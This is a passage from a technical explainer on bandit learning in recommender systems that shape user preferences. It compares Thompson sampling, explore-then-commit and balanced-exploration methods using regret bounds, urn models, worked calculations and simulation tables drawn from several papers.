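where q is the mean of the better arm, p the mean of the worse one, Δ the difference between them, and C a constant that depends on ε and on both means. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* gives a similar bound without the log log T, and with a remainder of order 1/ε².

K(p, q) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

K(p, q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

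K(p, q) measures how quickly reactions to an arm with mean p rule out a mean of q. After the worse arm has been shown n times, the chance that its posterior draw reaches q is roughly e^(−nK(p, q)). This chance falls to 1/T once the arm has been shown (log T)/K(p, q) times, and the algorithm almost never picks it from then on.

In the symmetric example, the arms for cookery fans have means 0.9 and 0.3, and K(0.3, 0.9) is 1.03. The recommender shows them the wrong series about 0.97 log T times, losing 0.6 of a type 1 user each time, so they contribute 0.58 log T to the leading term of the regret. For football fans, the means are 0.7 and 0.1, and K(0.1, 0.7) is 0.79, which adds 0.76 log T. The total is 1.34 log T, or about 9.2 type 1 users with 1,000 visitors.

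Here are the leading terms for all five matrices on which Nadkarni and colleagues compare the two algorithms:

| (b11, b12, b21, b22) | Cookery fans | Football fans | Total | Total at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.96 log T | 2.19 log T | 3.15 log T | 21.8 |
| (0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7) | 0.96 log T | 1.63 log T | 2.60 log T | 17.9 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5) | 1.30 log T | 2.43 log T | 3.73 log T | 25.8 |
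| (0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6) | 1.30 log T | 2.47 log T | 3.77 log T | 26.0 |
| (0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9) | 0.58 log T | 0.76 log T | 1.34 log T | 9.2 |

For an ordinary bandit, no good algorithm can improve on the leading term. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) proved that any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T, whatever the means are, must show a worse arm at least log T/K(p, q) times on average as T grows. An algorithm that tested it less often would sometimes miss an arm that was actually better.

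This lower bound allows the two means to take any values, but the preference-shaping model restricts them. By definition, football fans like the football series at least as much as the cookery series. In the symmetric example, suppose the recommender has shown football fans the cookery series often enough to be sure that b21 is about 0.7. Then b22 must be at least 0.7, so the two add up to at least 1.4 and the cookery series is the right choice. The recommender can conclude this without ever showing football fans the football series.

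Thompson sampling ignores the restriction because it gives b21 and b22 separate flat distributions. The 0.76 log T for football fans, which is more than half of its leading term in this example, is therefore avoidable in principle. The same shortcut would work for the matrices (0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6), in which b21 is 0.6. It doesn't work for cookery fans, because even if b11 is known to be 0.9, b12 could be below 0.1, and the football series would then be the better choice for them.

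The leading terms are also of little use when a gap is tiny, because the logarithm's multiplier becomes very large. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* gives a second bound that holds for any gap and is of order √(T log T) for two arms. Applying it to each type gives the same order for the whole population. *Achieving adaptivity and optimality for multi-armed bandits using Exponential-Kullback Leibler Maillard Sampling* (2025) notes that this is within a factor of √(log T) of the best possible worst-case rate.

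### Why the standard proofs take more work

Many other bandit algorithms are optimistic: they show the arm whose mean could plausibly be highest, given the data. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) proves logarithmic regret for several of them with one short argument that requires only a guarantee that the estimates stay close to the true means. The argument does not extend to Thompson sampling, because its random draws satisfy no such uniform guarantee. About half the draws are too low even when the distribution is tightly concentrated around the true mean.

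Kaufmann and colleagues explain that the main difficulty is showing that the algorithm tries the better arm often enough. A few bad early reactions could make that arm look poor, and the algorithm might then rarely show it for a long time. They prove that this is unlikely. For some b between 0 and 1, the probability that the better arm has been shown at most t^b times after t visitors has a finite sum over all t. If the better arm went unshown for a long time, the algorithm would keep showing the worse one and would estimate its mean precisely. A draw for the better arm would then soon beat the worse arm's draw.

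*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* proves its bound by comparing the two arms' probabilities of being shown at each step. When the worse arm's estimate and draw are both reasonable, its probability is at most some multiple of the better arm's. That multiple changes only when the better arm is shown again, and on average it shrinks exponentially with the number of times the better arm has been shown.

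### What the bounds promise for 1,000 visitors

None of these theorems guarantees that regret will be near 9.2 after 1,000 visitors in the symmetric example. Kaufmann and colleagues leave most of their constant unspecified, but they give a formula for one part of it. With ε at 0.1, that part alone allows about 13,600 mistakes with each type. Setting ε to 1 reduces that number to 278 but doubles the logarithmic term.

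The published explore-then-commit bound of 6.67 log T is five times Thompson sampling's 1.34 log T, but the two figures are therefore not directly comparable. The first is an upper bound, about four times the regret of a well-chosen trial with 1,000 visitors. The second is a leading term that omits the constants, so actual regret can be higher, though it can also be lower, as it was in the film-rating tests. When only the leading terms are compared, explore-then-commit has twice the regret of Thompson sampling.

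One guarantee has no unspecified constants. In *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, Sellke and Valiant (2026) prove that at any fixed horizon, Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes on average as any other policy that also has to learn the means from data. Their proof, which they credit to an early version of the AI model GPT-5.6, covers any number of arms. Other researchers had already proved the two-arm case, which is the one that matters for the urn.

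For example, among the first 500 cookery fans, Thompson sampling shows the wrong series on average at most twice as often as the best possible policy would. The average is over all values of b11 and b12, each equally likely, so the guarantee doesn't hold for every individual matrix. It also applies to the number of mistakes, without weighting them by the gap. The result extends to a random number of users only if that number is independent of the arms. The number of cookery fans among the first 1,000 visitors isn't independent, because it depends on how people react to the two series.

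A simpler algorithm may do better than Thompson sampling at such horizons. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study a rule that shows each arm once and from then on always shows the arm with the highest score,

(S + α)/(N + β),

where N is the number of showings, S is the number of successes among them, and α and β are settings that the designer chooses. With suitable settings, an arm with few showings keeps a high score, so the algorithm does not abandon it after one or two failures.

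Part of this rule's regret comes from trying the worse arm before dropping it. The rest is the gap times T, multiplied by the probability that the algorithm settles on the worse arm for good. Stronger settings reduce that probability exponentially but make the algorithm slower to drop a bad arm. Because the probability never reaches zero, regret eventually grows linearly with T. In finite-horizon experiments by Zhou and colleagues, however, well-tuned versions consistently matched or beat Thompson sampling. A recommender could use the same rule for each type, counting favourable updates as successes.

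Average regret can also hide rare runs with very large regret. Fan and Glynn (2021) showed in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that for certain families of rewards, algorithms that reach the Lai–Robbins limit have a regret distribution with a very heavy tail, in which regret ten times as large is only about ten times as rare.

Likes and dislikes produce a thinner tail. For the matrix (0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6), for example, the rule shows football fans the cookery series. The chance that the first ten football fans to see it all dislike it is about 1 in 10,000. The distribution for b21 would then be Beta(1, 11). If the recommender had meanwhile learned that the football series leads to a favourable update 40% of the time, about 275 more football fans would see the wrong series, on average, before one saw the cookery series again. The loss would be about 55 type 1 users, twice the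 leading term for the whole population at 1,000 visitors. By the same rough calculation for longer runs of dislikes, a loss ten times as large is about 60 times as rare.

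## What do the simulations show, including more types and a rival recommender?

Nadkarni and colleagues compared explore-then-commit and Thompson sampling on simulated populations with a growing urn, averaging 1,000 runs of 1,000 users for each matrix. Thompson sampling came closer to the optimal path in every two-type case they show.

For the four matrices that illustrate the optimal rule, the plots show explore-then-commit with whichever trial length from 1 to 1,000 visitors left the most type 1 users at the end. No real service could choose its trial this way, because it would have to serve the same audience 1,000 times. Thompson sampling did better on all four matrices without such tuning. The regret curves are a little less fair to explore-then-commit, because the trial length that is best for the final population is not the one that minimises one-step regret.

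For the symmetric matrix (0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9), the paper cites the overlong trial of about 154 visitors that its theorem prescribes. Starting from an urn of ten evenly split balls, the optimal rule would bring the expected type 1 share to 87% after 1,000 users. A random trial of 154 visitors lowers this to 79%, but one of 30 visitors lowers it only to about 84%, even allowing for wrong commitments. Much of Thompson sampling's lead in this case could therefore come from the prescribed trial length.

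The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of final values, and does not state how many balls the urn starts with. That number matters a great deal. The next table gives the expected type 1 share after 1,000 users for the matrix (0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6), calculated from the model for an evenly split start:

| Balls at the start | Optimal rule throughout | Random for 100 users, then optimal | Random throughout |
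|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.0% | 71.2% | 54.2% |
| 100 | 71.0% | 67.8% | 53.3% |
| 1,000 | 58.8% | 57.9% | 51.4% |

A trial of 100 visitors loses almost six percentage points in the smallest urn and less than one in the largest. The simulations can therefore show which algorithm is better, but not how much an advertiser would gain by switching.

Comparing the algorithms requires averaging over many runs. With ten balls at the start, the final share in a single run has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the worse algorithm could easily beat the better one by luck. The average of 1,000 runs has a standard error of only about 0.1 points. Pemantle reports a theorem on Friedman's urn in which the effect of early luck depends on a number ρ, which corresponds to a = 1 − d1 − d2 in the recommender's urn. If ρ is above one half, early fluctuations persist and grow like n^ρ, where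 n is the number of draws. If it is below one half, later noise of order √n outweighs them. Under the optimal rule, a is at most 0.5 for all five matrices, so in a single long run the noise is at least as large as the effect of a learner's early mistakes.

### Why gradual learning helps in a growing urn

Some of Thompson sampling's advantage does not depend on influence, because having to commit also raises regret in the ordinary bandit problem, as Garivier and colleagues showed. In the growing urn, the timing of mistakes matters too, because earlier mistakes add more to the final shortfall. With the matrix (0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6) and ten starting balls again, a random trial of 100 visitors has a cumulative one-step regret of 12.6 type 1 users and a final shortfall of 58.5. A learner with the same total regret that also begins by guessing, but whose one-step regret then falls in proportion to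 1/(28 + t), would have a final shortfall of about 42, because more of its mistakes come when the urn is larger and each ball has less effect.

The gap widens with the horizon. Suppose a is positive under the optimal rule. If the trial lasts m visitors, the shortfall at the end of it is of order m, and it then grows by a factor of about (T/m)^a. With m of order log T, the final shortfall is of order

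T^a·(log T)^(1−a).

If Thompson sampling's one-step regret falls like 1/t, its final shortfall is of order T^a, without the logarithmic factor. The same result holds under the weaker assumption that cumulative regret after t visitors is at most of order log t, for every t. The standard bounds guarantee this because the algorithm does not depend on the horizon. Explore-then-commit can't remove its extra factor by shortening the trial, since a trial that grows more slowly than log T ends in a wrong commitment too often.

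These results are calculated from the model. Constant factors matter at realistic horizons because (log T)^(1−a) grows slowly. When a = 0.5, it is 2.6 for 1,000 users and 3.7 for a million.

### Why the fixed urn is different

For the fixed urn, Nadkarni and colleagues plot only the optimal policy and show no comparison of the two learners. The ranking of the learners might not carry over to this urn, because it recovers from early mistakes.

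Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial on severely ill patients, where every wrong treatment counts, with a company's tests of skin cream formulas, where only the formula it eventually sells matters. For three or more arms with rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that the lower an algorithm's guaranteed regret during the trial, the larger its possible error in the final choice. If regret grows logarithmically, the expected loss from the final choice can't fall faster than some power of the trial length, but that loss falls exponentially if the trial tests all arms equally.

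With a fixed urn and a long horizon T, an explore-then-commit recommender could spend half its visitors on a trial. The damage from the trial would fade exponentially during the other half, and the chance of committing to the wrong option would fall exponentially with the length of the trial. Thompson sampling keeps making occasional mistakes, so its final shortfall falls only about as fast as 1/T.

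For the symmetric matrix, with 100 balls and 1,000 visitors, a trial of 100 visitors leaves a shortfall of at most about 0.03 type 1 users. Thompson sampling would leave about 0.2 if its regret follows the leading term of its bound. This reverses the order, but the difference is negligible with about 87 type 1 users in the urn. Bubeck and colleagues also found that methods designed for low regret can make better final choices when the trial is short or moderate. If the fixed urn had 1,000 balls, 45% of a loss from the first visitor would remain after 1,000 visitors, so the recommender would still have reason to avoid early mistakes.

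### Three or more types

Nadkarni and colleagues extend the growing urn to any number of types, K, each with its own favourite arm. A like adds a ball of the type that prefers the arm shown. A dislike adds a ball of the user's own type if the arm shown was not their favourite. If it was their favourite, a dislike adds a ball of one of the other types, chosen uniformly at random.

The aim is still to raise the share of type 1. If the recommender knows the reward means, the best choice for the next step is as follows:

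- A type 1 user sees arm 1 if they are more likely to like it than to dislike any other arm. Otherwise they see the arm they are most likely to dislike.
- A user of any other type i sees arm 1 if b_i1 > (1 − b_ii)/(K − 1). Otherwise they see their own favourite, arm i.

The recommender never shows a type 2 user arm 3, because neither reaction could add a type 1 ball. Disappointing people becomes less useful as the number of types grows, because of the division by K − 1. Suppose football fans like the football series with probability 0.6 and the cookery series with probability 0.2. With two types, the recommender should show them football, because the 0.4 chance that they dislike it is greater than the 0.2 chance that they like cookery. With four types, only a third of their dislikes would benefit cookery, a chance of about 0.13 per showing. This is less than 0.2, so the recommender should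 show them cookery.

When the means are unknown, Nadkarni and colleagues again use Thompson sampling, which draws a K × K matrix at each step and applies the rule to it. They simulated three, four and five types. Users liked their favourite arm with probability 0.9 and each other arm with probability 0.7, or 0.6 with four types. Thompson sampling stayed close to the optimal path and ended with about 80% type 1 users each time. Random recommendations would lead to equal shares in the long run, such as 20% each with five types.

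The rule shows everyone arm 1 in all three cases, and its limits are 87.5% for three and five types and 85.7% for four. These are easy tests because all types other than type 1 are equally likely to like arm 1, so only the type 1 share affects what happens next. That share follows the same equation as with two types.

This extension has no regret bound. For type 1 users, the algorithm is ordinary Thompson sampling on a K-armed bandit, so the standard bound would apply. For the other types, a dislike of their favourite helps type 1 only with probability 1/(K − 1), and the standard theorem for rewards of 0 or 1 does not directly cover that comparison. A bound would also measure mistakes against a rule that looks only one step ahead, which can be the wrong standard once there are three types.

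### When a detour is better

Suppose the service adds a travel series. Football fans like cookery with probability 0.1, football with 0.9 and travel with 0.8. Travel fans like cookery with probability 0.85 and travel with 0.9. Cookery fans like cookery with probability 0.9, and football and travel with 0.5 each.

The next-step rule shows everybody cookery. Only one football fan in ten responds by adding a cookery fan, so football fans remain common, and the long-run share of cookery fans is 64%. If the service shows football fans the travel series instead, they add no cookery fans directly, but eight in ten add a travel fan. Travel fans are easy to win over to cookery, so the long-run share of cookery fans rises to 85%.

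The detour soon overtakes the next-step rule. In a growing urn with 100 balls, a third of each type, the next-step rule is ahead for only about the first 40 users, and never by more than 0.3 percentage points. After 1,000 users, the expected cookery share is 73% with the detour and 61% without it.

With two types, looking one step ahead was enough because a single number described the population, and a higher number was never worse. With three, two populations can have the same share of cookery fans but different prospects, depending on who the others are. The best policy for a known horizon is still easy to calculate if the means are known. Let v_i(t) be the amount that one extra type i ball after t users adds to the expected final share of type 1. Working backwards from the last user,

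v_i(t) = v_i(t+1) + M_i(t+1)/(N0 + t),

where M_i(t+1) is the highest expected value of the new ball that any arm can produce from a type i user. The recommender should always choose the arm that achieves this maximum. Its choice depends on the user's type and on how many users are left, but not on the current mix of types. This result is not in the paper but follows from its update rule.

Only type 1 balls have any value after the last user, so the next-step rule is right for that user. In the example, the best policy shows football fans the travel series until about 180 users are left and then switches to cookery. The late switch adds less than 0.1 percentage points.

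The published Thompson sampling algorithm cannot find this route, however long it runs. It shows football fans only cookery or football, so it never learns how much they like travel.

*Influential Recommender System* (2022) uses a similar idea for individual users. It recommends a sequence of items, called an influence path, that starts close to the user's past interests and gradually leads to an item the user might not have wanted at first. But in the network model of *On personal recommendations in social networks*, a greedy policy, which doesn't plan ahead, reaches the target opinion in the shortest possible time.

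### A rival recommender

Nadkarni and colleagues also consider two recommenders that serve the same two types of user. System 1 is designed to increase the number of type 1 users, and system 2 the number of type 2 users. Users choose between them according to a *popularity matrix*, which holds a score for each system with each type. If system 1 has a score of 30 with cookery fans and system 2 has 10, a cookery fan goes to system 1 with probability 0.75. A like then adds 1 to the chosen system's score with that user's type, and a dislike adds 1 to the other system's score with that type. The population changes as before.

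In the simulations, both systems are given the reward means, and their only objective is to shape preferences. Each follows the rule that would be best if it had no rival. Because their objectives are opposed, they always show a given type opposite arms, and the system that shows a type its favourite becomes more popular with that type. If popularity were their only objective, both would show all users their favourite.

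There are two possible outcomes. If the rule tells system 1 to show both types their favourite, or neither, one system becomes more popular with everybody. If the rule tells system 1 to show both types the same arm, each type gathers at a different system. The simulations covered two matrices of each kind, with 1,000 steps. Here are the long-run averages that follow from the published update rules:

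| (b11, b12, b21, b22) | System 1's share of type 1 users | System 1's share of type 2 users | Type 1 share of population | Type 1 share if system 1 were alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6) | 86% | 67% | 70% | 80% |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9) | 25% | 12.5% | 33% | 75% |
| (0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8) | 62.5% | 33% | 47% | 67% |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 33% | 67% | 50% | 67% |

With the second matrix, system 1 pursues its goal by showing people things they dislike, and most of them leave for its rival. The type 1 share ends at 33%, less than half of what system 1 could achieve alone. With the third matrix, Nadkarni and colleagues report that the vast majority of each type ended up with its own system, but the update rules imply smaller majorities, with about 63% of type 1 users at system 1 and 67% of type 2 users at system 2.

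Nadkarni and colleagues ask whether the systems have equilibrium strategies, in which neither could do better by changing its own strategy alone, but do not derive any. If the systems are rewarded only for shaping preferences, the long-run averages give a partial answer. If system 1 copied its rival's choice for some type, those users would get the same treatment from both systems, so any popularity it gained would not help it shape their preferences. Mixing the two arms also does worse than following the rule. So if each system must keep one fixed policy forever, neither gains in the long run by abandoning its rule. This does not cover a system that first shows people their favourites to build an audience and starts shaping preferences later, or one that is rewarded for popularity itself. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest studying the second case next by giving popularity and shaping separate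 rewards.

*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) proves an equilibrium between competing platforms, but in a different model, where platforms can overstate how well their recommendations suit a user. If nothing checks these claims and the other platforms exaggerate as much as possible, no platform can gain by being more honest. When all platforms exaggerate this much, users learn nothing from comparing them and in effect choose at random.

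### What the simulations leave untested

The simulations used no data from real users. They compared the two learners on only five two-type matrices, all with gaps of at least 0.2 and positive a. Explore-then-commit always used a trial of fixed length. The simulations did not test a version whose trial length depends on the data, or an optimistic method such as an upper confidence bound algorithm. The recommender always saw each user's type, and the two competing systems did not have to learn anything.

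The simulated users also followed exactly the update rule from which the optimal policy was derived. With the matrix (0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5) and a fixed urn, that policy shows everybody the football series, which should bring the share of cookery fans to 83%. If dislikes had no effect on preferences, the same policy would eventually eliminate cookery fans, because some of them would come to like football and nobody would switch the other way. Thompson sampling could estimate the reward means accurately and still follow the wrong policy, because it learns what people like but assumes a fixed rule for how their reactions change the population.

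## What changes when types are hidden and the aim is to collect rewards?

Many services know nothing about a new visitor, and most would rather collect likes than win people over to cookery. Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2019) study such a platform in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*. As in the growing urn, satisfied visitors attract others with the same taste, but the platform never sees what a visitor prefers. A standard bandit algorithm can then have regret that grows in proportion to the number of visitors.

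### One like can reverse the evidence

In this model each arm has a tally, which is the number of likes it has received plus a starting value for its initial popularity. The next visitor prefers arm a with probability

(tally of a)^α / (sum of (tally)^α over all arms).

The exponent α sets how strongly past likes influence who arrives. If α is 0, they have no effect. If α is 1, the arrival probabilities are proportional to the tallies of likes, as in an urn. If α is above 1, a lead in likes turns into a bigger lead in arrivals. A visitor may prefer one arm, both or neither. Visitors who prefer the arm they are shown like it with a fixed probability, which is the arm's reward mean. Other visitors never like it. A failed recommendation leaves every tally unchanged, unlike a dislike in the growing urn.

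Shah and colleagues simulate an example with α = 1, reward means of 0.5 for the cookery series and 0.3 for the football series, and starting values of 1. Half of the first visitors prefer cookery, so showing it earns a like with probability 0.25, compared with 0.15 for football. If football gets the first like, its tally rises to 2, and the worse series becomes more likely to please the next visitor, with a probability of 0.2 compared with about 0.17 for cookery.

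When a visitor does not like the cookery series, the service can't tell whether the series is weak or the visitor is a football fan. An algorithm that treats every missing like as evidence about the series will underrate the series with fewer fans and show it less. The other series then collects more likes, attracts more fans and is rated even higher.

Shah and colleagues measure regret against an oracle that shows everybody the best arm from the start, which makes it a form of policy regret. In the example, the oracle would collect about 14,990 likes from 30,000 visitors, rather than 15,000, because not everybody prefers cookery at first. The oracle can be a poor standard over a short horizon. If football started at 100 and cookery at 1, showing cookery to the first ten visitors would earn 0.05 likes on average, while showing football would earn about 3.

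The table gives the published growth rates of regret for a horizon of T visitors:

| | α below 1 | α = 1 | α above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any algorithm | T^(1−α)·(log T)^α | (log T)² | (log T)^α |
| Upper confidence bounds | T | T | T |
| Random explore-then-commit | at least T^(1−α)·(log T)^(α/(1−α)) | at least T^0.375 in the example | T |
| Balanced exploration | slightly above the lower bound | slightly above the lower bound | slightly above the lower bound |
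| Balanced exploration with elimination | equal to the lower bound | equal to the lower bound | equal to the lower bound |

### Where the second logarithm comes from

At α = 1, the lowest achievable regret grows as log² T instead of the usual log T, because exploring also changes the recommender's audience.

To prove this, Shah and colleagues look at the tallies after T^γ visitors, for some γ between 0 and 1. If cookery has few likes by then, the recommender has already lost likes in proportion to T^γ. If football has few, the recommender cannot rule out that football is the better series, in which case it would lose a similar number. A policy with low regret in both cases must therefore usually collect some multiple of log T likes from each series.

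The football likes stay in the tally. Even if the service shows only cookery from then on, the fraction of visitors who don't prefer cookery after t visitors is roughly a multiple of (log T)/t. Summed over the remaining visitors, this gives a loss on the order of (log T)² likes. The oracle never adds to football's tally, so it loses only about log T likes in this way. When α is below 1, the fraction shrinks more slowly, and the same sum gives T^(1−α)·(log T)^α.

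The published rates for α above 1 appear to be too high, based on a calculation that is not in the paper. Suppose the recommender collects n likes for each series and then commits to cookery. After k more likes, the fraction of visitors who don't prefer cookery is about 1/(1 + (1 + k/n)^α). For α above 1, these fractions add up to a constant multiple of n, however long the horizon. Collecting the initial likes also takes a constant multiple of n visitors, so total regret is of order n, and n needs to be only slightly larger than log T. This implies that balanced exploration does better than the published lower bound, so that bound cannot be right for α above 1. The proof of that bound treats a sum as constant when it shrinks as T grows.

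### How optimism shuts out the better arm

An upper confidence bound algorithm adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and shows the arm with the highest total. Shah and colleagues use a bonus of √(γ·log t/n) for an arm that has been shown n times after t visitors, where γ is now a setting of the algorithm. The bonus grows slowly while an arm is not being shown, so in the ordinary problem every arm is eventually shown again.

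Under self-reinforcing arrivals, that chance may come too late. Suppose γ is 3, as in the simulations, and the cookery series has had 300 showings without a like. Football's average is about 0.3, so the algorithm won't show cookery again until cookery's bonus exceeds 0.3, which takes until at least about visitor 8,000. By then football has more than 2,000 likes, and the probability that the next visitor prefers cookery is about 1 in 2,300. After 400 showings without a like, the next showing comes after visitor 160,000, when that probability is about 1 in 49,000.

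Each failure multiplies the wait, and the number of football fans grows with the wait. Cookery's chances of a first like therefore shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and with positive probability it never gets one. Shah and colleagues prove this for every positive α, and also for some forms of influence so weak that popularity grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the tally. If the best series never gets a like, the service loses a fixed amount per visitor, so average regret is linear.

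### Why a random trial is not enough

More exploration helps, but choosing arms at random does not solve the problem. Shah and colleagues consider a policy that shows random arms to the first m visitors, then commits to the arm with the most likes.

Suppose cookery has had no likes after t visitors. Nearly everybody then prefers football, which has been shown half the time and has about 0.15t likes. The next visitor prefers cookery with probability 1/(0.15t), sees it with probability 0.5 and, if both happen, likes it with probability 0.5. The chance of a first like is therefore about 1.67/t. These chances add up to 1.67 log m over the trial, so the probability that cookery still has no likes at the end is of order m^(−1.67).

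In an ordinary trial, the probability of error falls exponentially with length. Here, doubling the trial only divides this probability by about three. The regret is at least of order m from the trial and T·m^(−1.67) from committing to football. The two are equal when m is about T^0.375, so regret grows at least as fast as T^0.375. In general the exponent is

μ_football/(μ_football + θ·μ_cookery),

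where each μ is a reward mean and θ is cookery's starting value. With means of 0.3 and 0.5 and a starting value of 1, this is 0.3/0.8. With a starting value of 3, it would be 0.3/1.8, or about 0.17.

The true rate is worse, because the trial also goes wrong if cookery gets some likes but fewer than football. In a random trial, football's tally grows roughly as the 0.6th power of cookery's, and from this one can calculate that the probability of a wrong commitment falls only as m^(−0.67). The best achievable regret is then of order T^0.6. For 30,000 visitors, Shah and colleagues use a trial of √T, or about 173 visitors. By a similar calculation, this trial picks the wrong series about 15% of the time. Each wrong commitment loses about 6,000 likes, so the average loss from wrong commitments alone is around 900 likes.

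### Keeping the tallies level

*Balanced exploration* avoids the early imbalance. It repeatedly shows the arm with the fewest likes so far until every arm has at least n likes. It then commits to the arm that reached n likes in the fewest showings.

Keeping the likes equal soon splits the visitors about evenly between the two series, so a zero is equally ambiguous for both and the comparison is fair. A series that starts badly gets more showings, which gives it a chance to recover. The algorithm needs to know the horizon but not α or the starting values. To be safe without them, it sets n to log T times a factor that grows very slowly, such as log log T, and this factor accounts for the small excess over the lower bound.

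In the simulations, n is 2·log T·log log T, which is about 48 likes for each series when there are 30,000 visitors in total. Collecting these likes takes about 500 visitors on average. The algorithm then almost always picks cookery, and when it does, its regret calculated from the model should be about 430 likes. About 280 of those are lost after it has made this correct choice, because the football likes from the trial still attract visitors who don't prefer cookery.

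A variant drops an arm as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough. To correct for hidden types, it divides each like by the share of visitors who prefer that arm, so a cookery like counts as 2 if half the visitors prefer cookery and as 10 if a tenth do. The average of these weighted rewards is an unbiased estimate of the reward mean. Calculating the weights requires α and every starting value. Shah and colleagues conjecture that a brief initial run of balanced exploration could remove the need for the starting values, since a starting value matters little once an arm has many likes.

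This variant has the better guarantee, but its performance depends heavily on a setting p, which controls the width of its confidence intervals. For the example, the proof uses p = 10. At that setting, eliminating football would take more than 200,000 visitors on average, seven times the simulated horizon. Shah and colleagues instead try p = 2.5 and p = 0.5, which works much better. By the same calculation, eliminating football would take about 13,500 visitors with p = 2.5 and 540 with p = 0.5.

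The simulations confirm this sensitivity. In them, random explore-then-commit did as badly as the upper confidence bound algorithm, even though a trial of √T visitors worked much better than one of log T. Plain balanced exploration was fairly robust to changes in its own setting. All results are for two arms and α = 1.

### When users choose and the service pays

A shop or streaming service usually offers a whole catalogue and lets people choose. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences*, model this case. Visitors choose arms with the same probabilities as in the model of Shah and colleagues, but the service can only influence the choice by paying people to take a particular arm. If a visitor would choose the cookery series with probability λ, a payment raises this to

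(λ + G)/(1 + G),

where G is the strength of the incentive. A zero is no longer ambiguous, because the visitor chose the series and then did not like it. The average reward from each series is therefore a fair estimate of its mean.

The main algorithm, At-Least-n Explore-Then-Commit, has three phases:

1. *Exploration:* The service pays visitors to choose the arm with the fewest likes until every arm has at least n.
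2. *Exploitation:* It pays for the arm with the highest average reward until that arm has produced at least half of all likes.
3. *Self-sustaining:* It stops paying and relies on the arm's popularity to attract more people who want it.

Zhou and colleagues prove that regret and total payments are both of order log T under three conditions. G must be above 1, so that more than half of visitors choose the arm the service is paying for, however unpopular it was. The number n must be at least q log T, where q is twice the largest mean among the worse arms divided by the square of the smallest gap. Finally, α must be above 1, so that one arm eventually takes over without further payments.

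The last condition is needed because the third phase has to run by itself. With means of 0.5 and 0.3 and α = 0.2, only about 53% of visitors would choose cookery in the long run, and regret would be linear. At α = 1, every arm keeps a random positive share only if the means are equal, though Zhou and colleagues state this without that restriction. If the means are unequal, the better series takes over, because the result that Shah and colleagues prove for their random trial also applies to this urn. The takeover is slow, and with means of 0.5 and 0.3 regret is of order T^0.6.

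In the simulations, football starts with a value of 100 and cookery with 1. The means are again 0.3 and 0.5, α is 1.5 and G is 1.5. The condition on q gives exactly 15, the same value that Zhou and colleagues found to be best. Without payments, regret grew linearly. Under the update rule, cookery's tally grows faster than football's in percentage terms only once it exceeds 36% of football's, and it starts at 1%. Paying only during exploration also failed, because equalizing the two series' likes still leaves football with its head start of 100. The full three-phase policy kept regret logarithmic.

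Zhou and colleagues then weakened the incentive, and regret no longer showed a sublinear trend once G was small enough. The next table, calculated from the model, shows what happens at the start, when hardly anybody would choose cookery unprompted and the service pays for it:

| Incentive strength G | Visitors who choose cookery | Cookery likes per 100 visitors | Football likes per 100 visitors |
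|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 30 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 8 | 25 |

With the weaker incentives, football's lead grows even while the service is paying people to choose cookery.

Lost likes and payments can still be large when they grow logarithmically. For this example, the theorem's bounds are about 96·log T lost likes and 750·log T in payments, at 1.5 per payment. A second policy, UCB-List, needs no value for q. It drops arms whose confidence intervals fall below another arm's and pays for the least-chosen arm that remains. Confidence bounds are safe here because the averages are fair. In simulations with three arms, UCB-List did better than the first policy.

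### Has anybody analysed Thompson sampling in these models?

Neither Shah and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues analyse or simulate Thompson sampling. *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the nearest regret bound. In its model, customers always choose the product with the highest average rating unless a shop pays them to try another. The payment equals the difference between the two products' average ratings, and paid customers inflate their ratings by at most l times the payment.

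The shop can choose which product to promote by Thompson sampling, by upper confidence bounds or by an ε-greedy rule, which usually picks the best average but sometimes picks at random. Liu and colleagues give bounds of order log T on regret and payments for all three. They also simulated nine products with means from 0.1 to 0.9:

| | Regret without inflation | Regret with l = 1.1 | Number of payments with l = 1.1 |
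|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 25 | 75 | 106 |
| ε-greedy | 160 | 317 | 308 |
| Upper confidence bounds | about 350 | 854 | 3,374 |

Thompson sampling did best partly because it rarely had to pay, so few ratings were inflated. The proof of its bound has a gap because it assumes that whenever two products' average ratings differ, they differ by at least some fixed amount. In general no such amount exists, since running averages can come arbitrarily close to each other before they settle.

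The result also has little bearing on self-reinforcing arrivals, because in this model a payment distorts the rating but does not change who comes next or how good the products are. The distortion fades as payments become rare. Later work extends the approach to rewards that change over time (*Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, 2024) and to infinitely many arms (*Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits*, 2025).

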